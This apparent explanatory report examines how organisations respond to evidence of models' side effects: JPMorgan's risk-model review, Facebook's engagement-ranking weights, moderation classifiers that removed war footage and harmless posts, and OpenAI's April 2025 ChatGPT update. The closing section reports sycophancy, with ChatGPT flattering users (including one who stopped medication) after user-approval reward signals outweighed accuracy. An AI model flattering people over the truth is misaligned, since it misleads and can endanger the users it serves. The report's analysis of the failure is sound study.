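JPMorgan's reviewers worked outside the office that built the model, and they found a weakness in it, but they had no safe way to delay approval. The office was in breach of its limit until they approved the model, so each day of checking caused visible trouble for colleagues, while the harm from a bad approval was uncertain and lay in the future. A bank could reduce this pressure by keeping the old model binding until the review is finished, and by not letting a change of model resolve an existing breach. The traders would then have had to reduce their positions or openly ask for a higher limit, however long the review took.

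An approval with conditions also needs an expiry date. The 2011 guidance suggested deadlines for temporary exceptions to a bank's validation rules, and a deadline would have helped with the spreadsheets too. If permission to use the model had lapsed unless the office automated the calculation by a set date, the reviewers would not have had to remember to follow up, and the office would have had a reason to do the work.

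Reviewers need some information from sources other than the people who want the model approved. At JPMorgan, this would have included daily results for a proper back-test and the other risk measures, whose differences from the new VaR needed explaining. Reviewers would also have talked to the traders about their positions. Traders are poor judges of a model that sets their own limits, but they know which positions they could not sell quickly.

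## Facebook's engagement score and the staff who measured its effects

Facebook had plenty of evidence about the formula that orders its users' feeds, whereas JPMorgan's reviewers approved a model with too little evidence of how it performed. From 2018 onwards, Facebook's data scientists and "integrity" staff, whose job was to reduce harmful content, measured the formula's side effects, but they needed executives' agreement to change it.

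The public knows about their work mainly because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed thousands of internal pages to American regulators and Congress in 2021. Those pages are only a partial record. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* reports a former integrity worker's warning that outsiders easily misread employees' posts on the company's message boards, so one person's post is weaker evidence than a survey or a test.

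### How a feed turns reactions into a score

Facebook's software scores each available post for each user and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top of the News Feed. In January 2018 the company gave the feed a new goal, *meaningful social interactions* (MSI). A month earlier, in *Hard Questions* (2017), it had described the intended outcome as interactions with friends and family that improve people's relationships offline. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported a business motive too. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

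Facebook could not measure meaning, so it counted interactions and assigned points to each kind. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* takes the launch values from an internal note of December 2017. A like earned 1 point. An emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" earned 5, as did a reshare without added text. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30, and a comment needed only about five different words to qualify as significant. Hagey and Horwitz give the same values, but their account differs from Metz's on replies to event invitations. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

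The team had little over a month to choose these weights. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to estimate how many more posts people would write in response. The weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting. Many respondents put a low value on having their posts reshared, and they cared more about who responded than how. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

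The feed has to rank a post before the user has reacted to it, so a model predicts the chance of each reaction. In simplified form,

score = closeness × Σ ( points for interaction k × predicted chance of k )

The real formula could draw on more than 10,000 signals, but an invented example shows the principle. Suppose a close friend writes about coming home from hospital, and a member of a neighbourhood group insults a politician. Each cell gives the predicted chance and the points it contributes.

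| Interaction | Points | Friend's news | Group member's insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 40%: 0.40 | 5%: 0.05 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 5% ("love"): 0.25 | 12% ("angry"): 0.60 |
| Plain reshare | 5 | 0%: 0 | 4%: 0.20 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 2%: 0.60 | 6%: 1.80 |
| Total | | 1.25 | 2.65 |
| Closeness | | × 1 | × 0.5 |
| Score | | 1.25 | 1.33 |

The insult ranks first, even though the user is eight times as likely to like the friend's news and the formula halves the points for group members. Most of the insult's score comes from comments, and a comment is worth 30 points whether it is grateful or abusive. If the same quarrel broke out among close friends, it would score 2.65, more than twice as high as the news from hospital.

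### Who noticed, and when

In late 2017, before the launch, an employee warned that favouring "controversial" posts, including those that made users angry, might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague replied, "It's possible", according to Merrill and Oremus (2021) in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*.

The change worked by Facebook's usual measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent fell, as Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had predicted, but a 2019 research note cited by Metz lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the measures that rose.

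When data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had gone down. One memo did report a benefit: people found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the new ranking "isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions". He cited a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment was long enough to count as significant and every share was plain, the post earned 545,000 points before any adjustment for closeness, the same as 545,000 likes. Peretti had a stake in the ranking, since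 BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year. But he also knew which posts his staff were proud of and which they made because they felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform", which Facebook's records of clicks and comments could not show.

Facebook's researchers checked the complaint and reported in a November 2018 memo, "Does Facebook reward outrage?", that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks. The pattern held across 13 other popular publishers and sites. The memo concluded that the financial incentives Facebook's algorithms created did not appear to fit the company's mission.

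Political parties gave the most detailed warning. A Facebook team interviewed parties around Europe and reported on 1 April 2019 that they believed the 2018 change had altered politics "for the worse". One Polish party's social media managers estimated that the algorithm had led them to shift from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but that "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

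Political parties have reason to blame an algorithm for their own conduct, and outside data only partly support the Polish parties' account. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, examined the parties' official pages for a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). He found that negative posts were more likely to be widely shared after 2018, which fits what the parties said about incentives. But the opposition party, Civic Platform, seems to have become more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the governing party's main page became more positive after 2018. Facebook did not name the party in its report, and much of the fighting was on unofficial pages, so the 80% figure remains one team's estimate of its own work.

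Other outside data also leave the cause uncertain. About 14 months after the change, Nieman Lab reported findings from the tracking company NewsWhip that divisive topics had risen on Facebook and the angry reaction dominated many pages. The article added that such content might have risen anyway. Researchers who compared local American party pages found that engagement with Republican pages jumped on Facebook by autumn 2018 but not on Twitter. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that one of them, Kevin Reuning, said they could not tell the cause without seeing the algorithm.

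Some warnings depended on local knowledge. According to a note of 11 December 2019, people in Myanmar take a "haha" reaction to a serious post as an insult. The formula counted the reaction as a sign of a meaningful interaction in every country, including Myanmar.

### What happened to the proposals on reshares

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. Colleagues later focused on *downstream MSI*, a part of the formula that raised a post in a user's feed if the model predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A user might therefore see a post partly because it was likely to start arguments among strangers.

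Early tests showed that weakening this part for civic and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook adopted the change for those two categories in spring 2020. In April, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change. According to Stepanov's memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

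That condition made the fix very hard to approve. Staff complained that MSI counted hostile comments as meaningful. A change that reduced such comments would normally lower MSI, so the better it worked, the more harmful it would seem. Zuckerberg's concern was reasonable to the extent that MSI also counted friendly conversations, but a drop in the total couldn't show whether friendly or hostile comments had been lost.

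The limit to civic and health posts caused another problem, because software had to recognise those posts first. In the undated *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, Facebook's staff wrote that their civic classifier had poor coverage in many countries at risk of violence. They planned a month-long test there of three measures that would apply to posts regardless of their content: slowing posts that spread quickly, demoting deep reshares, and removing the downstream sharing prediction from all posts. They thought these measures would be easier to defend than judgements about individual posts. One employee commented that demoting deep reshares had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

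In August 2021 Facebook announced wider tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive topics the drawbacks of engagement measures outweighed the benefits, which the data scientists had been arguing for more than two years.

### How the angry reaction went from five points to none

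Facebook lowered all emoji reactions from five points to four in 2018 but kept their weights equal. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, "toxic" political posts and anti-vaccine content. By July staff were circulating a proposal to make several reactions worth no more than a like, or nothing. Managers dropped a worldwide version at the last minute. A staff member later explained that "the voice of caution won out", meaning the company preferred not to rank one emotion above another.

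Employees gave a serious reason for caution, pointing out that anger is a basic human emotion and may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. But weighting all reactions equally was also a judgement. When a user clicked the angry face to object to a post, the software counted the click in favor of showing more posts like it, even though Zuckerberg had once publicly suggested using that button to express dislike.

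Further research showed that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. In 2020 Facebook cut every reaction to 1.5 points, and that September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2. An internal document quoted by Metz shows that staff asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

After Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change, according to documents described by Merrill and Oremus. The rarity of angry reactions helps explain why activity did not fall. People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times, so even at five points each, angry reactions would have added only about 3% as many points as likes. But they were concentrated on the posts that worried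 the staff.

In the worked example, setting "angry" to zero lowers the insult's score from 1.33 to 1.03, below that of the friend's news. The same quarrel among close friends would still score 2.05, nearly all of it from comments, so the change fixed only part of the problem. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to the Washington Post's framing of the episode and offers a milder one, in which engineers had to choose some value for a new and stronger signal. That is a fair account of the original five points, but it doesn't explain why the weights stayed equal for so long after the 2019 findings.

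A data scientist found another flaw in 2019, in how scoring and demotion worked together. Facebook demoted posts it considered harmful by cutting their scores, often in half. A typical post scored a few hundred, but scores had no upper limit, and a few posts scored as high as a billion. A post with a score that high stayed at the top of the feed even after its score was halved.

Political risk may also have affected decisions. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin say in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* that internal documents show the company dropped some improvements for that reason. Facebook denied withholding changes because of their effect on any one party.

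### Facebook's reply

Facebook responded in *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to employees in autumn 2021. It said it had made the 2018 change because research showed that meaningful contact with friends and family was better for people's wellbeing, and that it had kept refining the formula. It accepted that the change made users more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views. But it said polarisation had begun rising in America decades before social media and had fallen in several countries where many people use Facebook, so a ranking change on one platform "cannot explain wider societal polarization".

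The company also denied that it promoted anger for profit. Zuckerberg called the idea "deeply illogical", saying that advertisers do not want their ads beside angry content. A spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook had tested the new system three times on some of its users before launch and had already been ranking posts by likes, comments and shares.

The historical argument is a good argument against the claim that Facebook is the main cause of political division. But the staff had claimed only that the formula rewarded hostile posts and encouraged publishers and parties to produce them, which could be true even if polarisation had mostly other causes. The tests before launch also offer limited reassurance, because a short test on a small share of users gives a political party no reason to change what it writes.

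### What independent experiments found

Experiments on other platforms support the claim that ranking by engagement makes a feed angrier. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 806 Twitter users recruited in February 2023. Each user rated the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking put first for them and the ten latest from accounts they followed, all shown in random order.

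The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD) overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets. They were also more hostile towards the reader's political opponents. Readers felt angrier after reading them, by 0.27 SD, and felt worse about those opponents, by 0.17 SD. Readers also felt slightly happier, so the ranking favoured emotion in general, though anger most of all.

The satisfaction results help explain how engagement could seem like a good objective. Across all tweets, users slightly preferred the ranked ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed. A company that looked only at the overall average would have seen a small improvement in satisfaction.

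One alternative is to rank posts by what users say they want. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets this way, anger and hostility fell, but users also saw fewer tweets from the other side. Almost all of the drop in hostility came from fewer attacks on users' own side, and attacks on their opponents were about as common as before. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with more might do better.

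Whether the ranking changes people's attitudes is much less clear. *Affective polarisation* is the tendency to like one's own political side and dislike the other. Researchers often measure it by asking people to rate each side from 0 to 100 and taking the difference. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier experiments. Studies run with Meta restored chronological feeds, removed reshares or showed fewer like-minded sources, and none of these changes affected polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) switched users of X, formerly Twitter, between algorithmic and chronological feeds, and found mixed effects on political opinions and none on affective polarisation.

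By contrast, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved polarising posts down users' X feeds for ten days and narrowed the gap between the two ratings by 2.1 points. The difference may arise because a chronological feed still contains every hostile post from the accounts a person follows, whereas Piccardi's team targeted those posts directly. Personalisation may also matter. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found in controlled experiments that rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking together increased audience polarisation and the consumption of ideologically extreme content.

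In the longest of these tests, Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to re-order, replace or add posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 American election. The 9,386 participants saw either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives, such as one that ranked posts with compassion or reasoning higher and posts with insults or outrage lower.

Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between the two ratings by 1.5 points, about as much as it grows in the United States in two and a half years, on average. The effect on the study's main index of polarisation was only 0.027 SD. It was statistically significant at the 5% level, which is modest evidence in a study with ten main outcomes, but all five alternatives had effects in the same direction. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy for opponents or support for political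 violence.

Reports of good experiences with the feed fell by 0.038 SD under the alternatives, mostly because of two versions, one that added news and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. The version that demoted outrage reduced polarisation by 0.042 SD without a significant loss of satisfaction.

Engagement changed little. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The drop on Facebook is consistent with the trade-off Zuckerberg worried about, though it was not obviously large enough to justify his worry. These figures cover only desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones.

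No experiment has tested what the European parties told Facebook in 2019. The experiments so far changed the feeds of a sample of users, while politicians and publishers kept writing for everyone else. Stray and colleagues expect a change across a whole platform to have a larger effect, because creators would adapt to it. A platform could test this by changing its ranking in some countries before others and comparing what parties post in the two groups.

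## Moderation filters that removed war evidence, cancer posts and harmless slang

Facebook's staff could measure the side effects of its feed from inside the company. Platforms also use software to decide which posts to remove, but most of the people who noticed that software's mistakes worked elsewhere. They included archivists of the Syrian war and researchers at a centre in Brazil, and they first had to get the companies' attention.

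### From labelled posts to removals

A moderation classifier is a model that estimates whether a post breaks a rule. Its developers train it on posts that people have labelled as violating or acceptable. The model gives each new post a score, usually between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold chosen by the platform, the platform either removes the post immediately or sends it to a human moderator. It can also use two thresholds, with software removing posts above the higher one and people judging those in between.

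If the score were a true probability p that the post breaks the rule, the best threshold would depend only on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let H be the harm of leaving up a post that breaks the rule, and W the harm of wrongly removing one that doesn't. Removal does less expected harm when

p × H > (1 − p) × W, which means p > W ÷ (W + H)

If removing an innocent post is as bad as leaving a violation up, the threshold for removal is a 0.5 probability that the post breaks the rules. If leaving a violation up is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1, and the platform will knowingly remove some posts that are almost 90% likely to be innocent.

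The formula assumes that the label matches the rule. But many rules depend on why someone posted something, to whom and in what setting, and a label based only on the image or the words omits that context.

### Syrian war footage on YouTube

Syria's independent media collapsed when the fighting began, so footage from ordinary citizens became an important part of the war's record, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Erroneously Removed Videos Showing Potential War Crimes In Syria, Activists Say* (2017). The Benton Institute's *Erasing History* quotes an official at the technology non-profit Benetech as saying that YouTube held about 4 million videos related to the war.

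In June 2017 Google, YouTube's owner, announced that it was using machine learning to find extremist material so that it could take down propaganda from groups such as Islamic State (ISIS) more quickly. The software also flagged large numbers of activists' videos, and about 900 Syria-related channels disappeared within a few days.

A company might train such a classifier by collecting a large number of ISIS videos and labeling them extremist, according to a joint paper by EFF, Syrian Archive, and Witness, three campaigning and archiving groups. That label captures what extremist videos look and sound like, but the policy was aimed at people who spread them as propaganda. The same film of an atrocity may be propaganda on a militant group's channel and evidence on an archivist's. Middle East Eye reported that the American journalist Alexa O'Brien lost videos that had served as evidence in the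 2013 trial of Chelsea Manning, the WikiLeaks source. Missing context most likely explains these removals, but outsiders could not confirm it. The three groups point out that it can be hard to work out why a classifier of this kind made a mistake.

YouTube's published figures would not have revealed that its software was removing war evidence. In August 2017, the company said that more than 75% of the videos it had removed for violent extremism in the past month had come down before any person flagged them. That percentage measures speed, so it goes up when the software removes a film of a barrel-bomb attack before anybody complains.

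The Syrian Archive, a collective of human rights activists, was better placed to notice because it already collected and catalogued such videos for investigators and journalists. It and similar groups complained to YouTube and the press, and YouTube's staff restored some of the videos. Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative website Bellingcat, said in ITPro's *YouTube wrongly removes Syria conflict videos* that a few wrong flags could get an entire channel deleted. Even a low error rate can therefore do a lot of damage. Suppose the software wrongly flags 1% of legitimate war videos, independently of one another, and three flags close a channel. A channel with 200 such videos would have about a one in three chance of being closed.

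The removals continued, in what Dia Kayyali of Mnemonic, the archive's parent organisation, called a "steady and ongoing bleeding-out of this body of evidence". In 2019 the archive's founder, Hadi Al Khatib, said YouTube had removed more than 200,000 videos of the kind that document bombings, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *YouTube takedowns are making it hard to document war crimes*. In March 2021 the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw reported that the archive had helped restore more than 650,000 videos removed since 2017, and that these were only a fraction of what YouTube had deleted. The two figures cover different periods and perhaps different kinds of video, so they do not give a rate, but they show that the archivists were still correcting the same kind of mistake four years later.

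Such videos can serve as legal evidence. The International Criminal Court used footage that the Syrian Archive found on social media to support an arrest warrant over war crimes in Libya, according to EFF's *Documentation of War Crimes Disappeared by Automated Tools*. Restoring a removed video makes it available to investigators again, but doesn't change the classifier unless the developers also add the video to the training data as an example of what to leave alone.

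### A breast-cancer post on Instagram

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a pink picture on Instagram, with a Portuguese title saying it was meant to raise awareness of the signs of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, each with an explanation underneath. Five showed uncovered female nipples, according to the Oversight Board's *Public Comment Appendix for 2020-004-IG-UA*. Facebook, which owns Instagram, automatically removed the post under its rules on adult nudity.

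The software correctly detected nudity in the picture, but the rules made an exception for breast-cancer awareness, and the company later accepted that the removal was a mistake. Even a perfect nipple detector would have flagged this post, because the exception depends on the picture's purpose. The user had written that purpose on the image.

The user appealed to the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that Facebook had set up to review its moderation decisions. Facebook restored the post after the Board selected the case, but the Board still ruled, and its *Case Decision 2020-004-IG-UA* overturned the original removal. The ruling let the Board address the system that had removed the post, rather than only the one user's case.

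The Board also invited public comments. Monteiro, Martins and colleagues (2021), writing for a Brazilian research centre, argued in *InternetLab’s comment on Oversight Board case 2020-004-IG-UA* that the removal was not an isolated incident and that the policy itself was at fault.

The Oversight Board recommended that Facebook tell users when software had moderated their posts, let them appeal to a person in certain cases, and get better at detecting text laid over images. The first two would also help the company find other kinds of errors. A user who doesn't know software made the decision may assume that a person considered the exception and rejected it.

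Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, updated in February 2025, describes the company's response, including its work on text overlays. Software that can detect the words "breast cancer" in a picture can send the post to a moderator instead of removing it. A moderator still has to check the post because anyone could add the same words to pornography. Better text detection also doesn't help with photographs that contain no text.

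### Drag performers and African American English

Perspective is a free tool from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that scores how "toxic" a piece of text is. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied the tool. It reports that publishers such as the New York Times and Vox Media built Perspective into their comment systems, and that the tool handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

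Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. But the instructions for labelling its training data allowed people to call a comment toxic for rudeness alone. The model therefore learned to recognise rude language, even in places where rudeness doesn't make people leave.

Linguists have described how LGBTQ people trade mock insults, partly to cope with hostility from others. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through Perspective for InternetLab. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The researchers then read the tweets and found words that would usually be offensive but had other meanings in LGBTQ speech. The study measured only scores, so it shows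 a risk of relying on Perspective for moderation, but not that any platform removed these tweets.

Perspective also gives African American English higher toxicity scores than it should. Hartmann and colleagues note that Sap and colleagues (2019) documented the same pattern in academic classifiers. The 2019 study also found that labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told it was probably in African American English, which suggests that some of the bias comes from the labels. Outsiders cannot establish the cause of Perspective's bias because Jigsaw never documented who its labellers were.

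Moderation filters sometimes miss abuse too. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. It also misses much implicit hate speech, which depends on background knowledge instead of rude words.

The scores are easy to misread as probabilities. Jigsaw adjusted them using a set of comments that was half toxic and half not. Even if a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of toxicity in that set, the chance would be only about 8% on a site where one comment in 100 is toxic, because the odds of 9 to 1 have to be multiplied by 1/99, the odds of toxicity on the site. A site that removed everything above 0.9, expecting to be right nine times out of ten, could be wrong far more often than it expected.

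The tool's errors have also affected other AI systems. Google and DeepMind reported using it to filter training text for language models, and researchers used it to grade such models' output. If the filter removes harmless African American English from the training text, a model may handle the dialect worse, and grading its output with the same tool will not reveal the problem.

Jigsaw deserves some credit for publishing its own finding that the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, and for then running a public competition to reduce that kind of bias. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's failures are unusually well documented because Jigsaw disclosed so much, and that closed competitors may be no better.

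Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says there is now less demand for a standalone tool and that it will not help users move to another. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can keep studying it. The most widely used open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on Jigsaw's own competition data, and according to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone. Newer models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take a written policy as part of their input. If someone at a platform knew that mock insults needed an exception, they could therefore add one to the policy without retraining the model.

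### Labellers who knew the neighbourhood

Archivists and users usually correct a classifier after it has made mistakes. Desmond Patton and colleagues at Columbia University brought in local knowledge earlier, while people were still labelling the data. They wanted software that could find tweets likely to lead to gang violence in Chicago, so outreach workers could step in.

Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, describe hiring two young men, one Black and one Latino, who had left gangs and were rebuilding their lives. At first the men did not see their knowledge as expertise, and they left out things that seemed obvious to them. The team had them go through tweets alongside people who didn't know the area, which showed the men what needed explaining.

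The men's readings changed labels in both directions. One tweet that appeared to be about a killing quoted lyrics by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk, and the team would have labelled it as aggression if the men hadn't recognised them. They also explained that a clapping-hands emoji could refer to shooting someone, and that some gang members call marijuana by the name of a rival they claim to have killed. An outsider would probably have missed both meanings.

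A second study, *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2022), compared two other local experts, a community member and an outreach worker, with two social work students. The students had received about two weeks of training, which covered the area and its gangs. All four labelled the same 1,851 tweets with images.

| Share of tweets labelled | Students | Local experts |
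|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 2.9% and 4.8% | 13.4% and 20.3% |
| Loss | 15.9% and 15.3% | 18.6% and 11.8% |
| Substance use | 11.7% and 17.2% | 12.6% and 12.3% |

When the experts and students disagreed about whether a tweet was aggressive, the experts were the ones who saw aggression about 95% of the time, often because of a hand gesture. A gang's sign shows allegiance when made upwards and contempt when made downwards. The students did not treat hand gestures as a sign of aggression at all, so hiring more students would probably not have revealed the problem. But when the groups disagreed about substance use in a tweet with a picture of a joint, the students were nearly always the ones who applied the label.

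These results complicate the lesson of the drag queens' tweets, because local knowledge can make a label stricter as well as more lenient. They don't prove that the experts were right. The two experts disagreed with each other about aggression in 13.4% of the tweets, and admitted that they had sometimes chosen the wrong label by accident. Patton and colleagues suggest that the groups feared different consequences. An expert who overlooks a threat may lose someone they know, while the students may have been wary of reinforcing stereotypes about young Black people. If so, each group's labels reflected a judgement about H and W, the harms of the two mistakes.

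Experts like these are hard to find, and no platform could ask them about every post. The researchers therefore trained a simple model to predict where the students and the experts would disagree. With only 50 tweets, it reached an F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, of about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for a baseline that used only the overall rate of disagreement. A platform could use such a model to choose which posts to show to people with local knowledge.

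The team decided to share its data and methods with violence-prevention groups but not with the police. A misread tweet can lead to an arrest, and the groups depend on the community's trust.

### The case for removing posts quickly

Platforms have good reasons for relying on software. People cannot watch everything users upload, and a propaganda video may have spread widely by the time a moderator reaches it. YouTube introduced its classifier while critics were attacking the company for hosting too much extremist material. That same year, Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. Zuckerberg has boasted that Facebook's systems take down more than 90% of terrorism-related content before anyone flags it, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The software presumably classified much of that material correctly.

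An invented example shows what a platform gives up at each threshold. Suppose users upload 1,000 propaganda videos, 2,000 videos documenting a war and a million others in one day. The war videos resemble the propaganda, so the classifier confuses the two far more often than it makes other mistakes.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda removed | 950 | 700 |
| Propaganda left up | 50 | 300 |
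| War documentation wrongly removed | 800 | 300 |
| Other videos wrongly removed | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share of removals that were right | 35% | 64% |

Moving to the high threshold saves 1,400 legitimate videos but leaves up 250 more propaganda videos, or one for every 5.6 saved. A platform that thinks a propaganda video does ten times as much harm as a wrongful removal should therefore keep the low threshold. That choice is defensible, but the figure of ten depends on how valuable the platform thinks evidence is as well as how dangerous it thinks propaganda is, and a war-crimes investigator might put it much lower.

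At the low threshold, the software removes only 0.18% of legitimate videos (the false-positive rate). A developer could truthfully report that 99.8% of legitimate videos stay up while the software removes 40% of the war documentation. The developer would discover this only by testing war documentation separately, and somebody would have to know to do that.

Human review improves the trade-off but requires more staff. The platform could automatically remove videos above the high threshold and send the 1,650 between the two thresholds to moderators. At five minutes each, that would take about 17 people working eight-hour days. If they made no mistakes, the platform would remove 950 propaganda videos and wrongly remove 400 legitimate ones instead of 1,800. However, 250 propaganda videos would stay up until a moderator reached them, and the software would still delete 300 videos documenting the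 war without human review. Moderators would also need to distinguish propaganda from war documentation, which someone unfamiliar with the war may not be able to do in five minutes.

### Looser rules since 2025

The largest platforms have recently become more willing to leave posts up. In January 2025 Meta said it would keep scanning automatically for serious violations such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, but would wait for a user's report before acting on less serious ones. It also said it would raise the confidence threshold for removing a post.

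This should mean fewer wrongful removals of banter and slang, but also more real abuse left up for longer. It does less for people who document wars, because Meta kept automatic scanning for terrorism, the category in which YouTube's software made its mistakes.

Hartmann and colleagues report that platforms have also cut their moderation workforces since 2024 and restricted researchers' access to data. The cuts leave fewer people to consider exceptions or hear appeals. The data restrictions make it harder for outsiders to repeat a study like InternetLab's, which depended on collecting and scoring the drag queens' tweets.

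## The ChatGPT update that testers doubted and OpenAI released

Critics of the moderation filters usually noticed mistakes only after posts had disappeared. At OpenAI, some employees had doubts about a new version of the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, before it came out. OpenAI went ahead with the release in April 2025 and withdrew the new version within days.

The fault was *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to seek a person's approval at the expense of accuracy or usefulness. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects user-reported examples. One user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

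OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, that they should not flatter users or agree with them all the time. But none of the update's release tests measured whether the model did so.

### How the thumbs-up button changed the objective

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem published on 2 May, explains how the company updates ChatGPT. Developers start with a model that has learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal answers. They then use *reinforcement learning*: the model writes answers to a prompt, several *reward signals* rate each answer, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. In simplified form,

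total reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is one signal's rating of the answer and each w is the weight that developers give that signal.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI has not published how it weighted this signal, but an invented example shows what can happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan, and the model could give a frank answer or a flattering one.

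| | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Total with 20% weight on thumbs | Total with 40% weight on thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training favours the frank answer when user approval has 20% of the weight, but the flattering one when it has 40%. If two teams each proposed moving 20% of the weight to user approval, each change would look harmless when tested alone, but together they would make training favour the flattering answer.

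The update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

A thumbs-down often means something went wrong, so the data was useful, but users were rating answers about their own plans or beliefs. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' ratings, and that the predicted ratings were too easy to raise.

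### What the four checks showed

*Offline evaluations* score a model on prepared sets of questions before release. OpenAI's evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good, including those on behaviour, but none of the evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users, but their work was not part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

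Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned malicious users seeking help to do harm, rather than well-meaning users with bad plans. They also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI mentions no failed safety evaluations in its account, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the final candidates scored among the best on safety.

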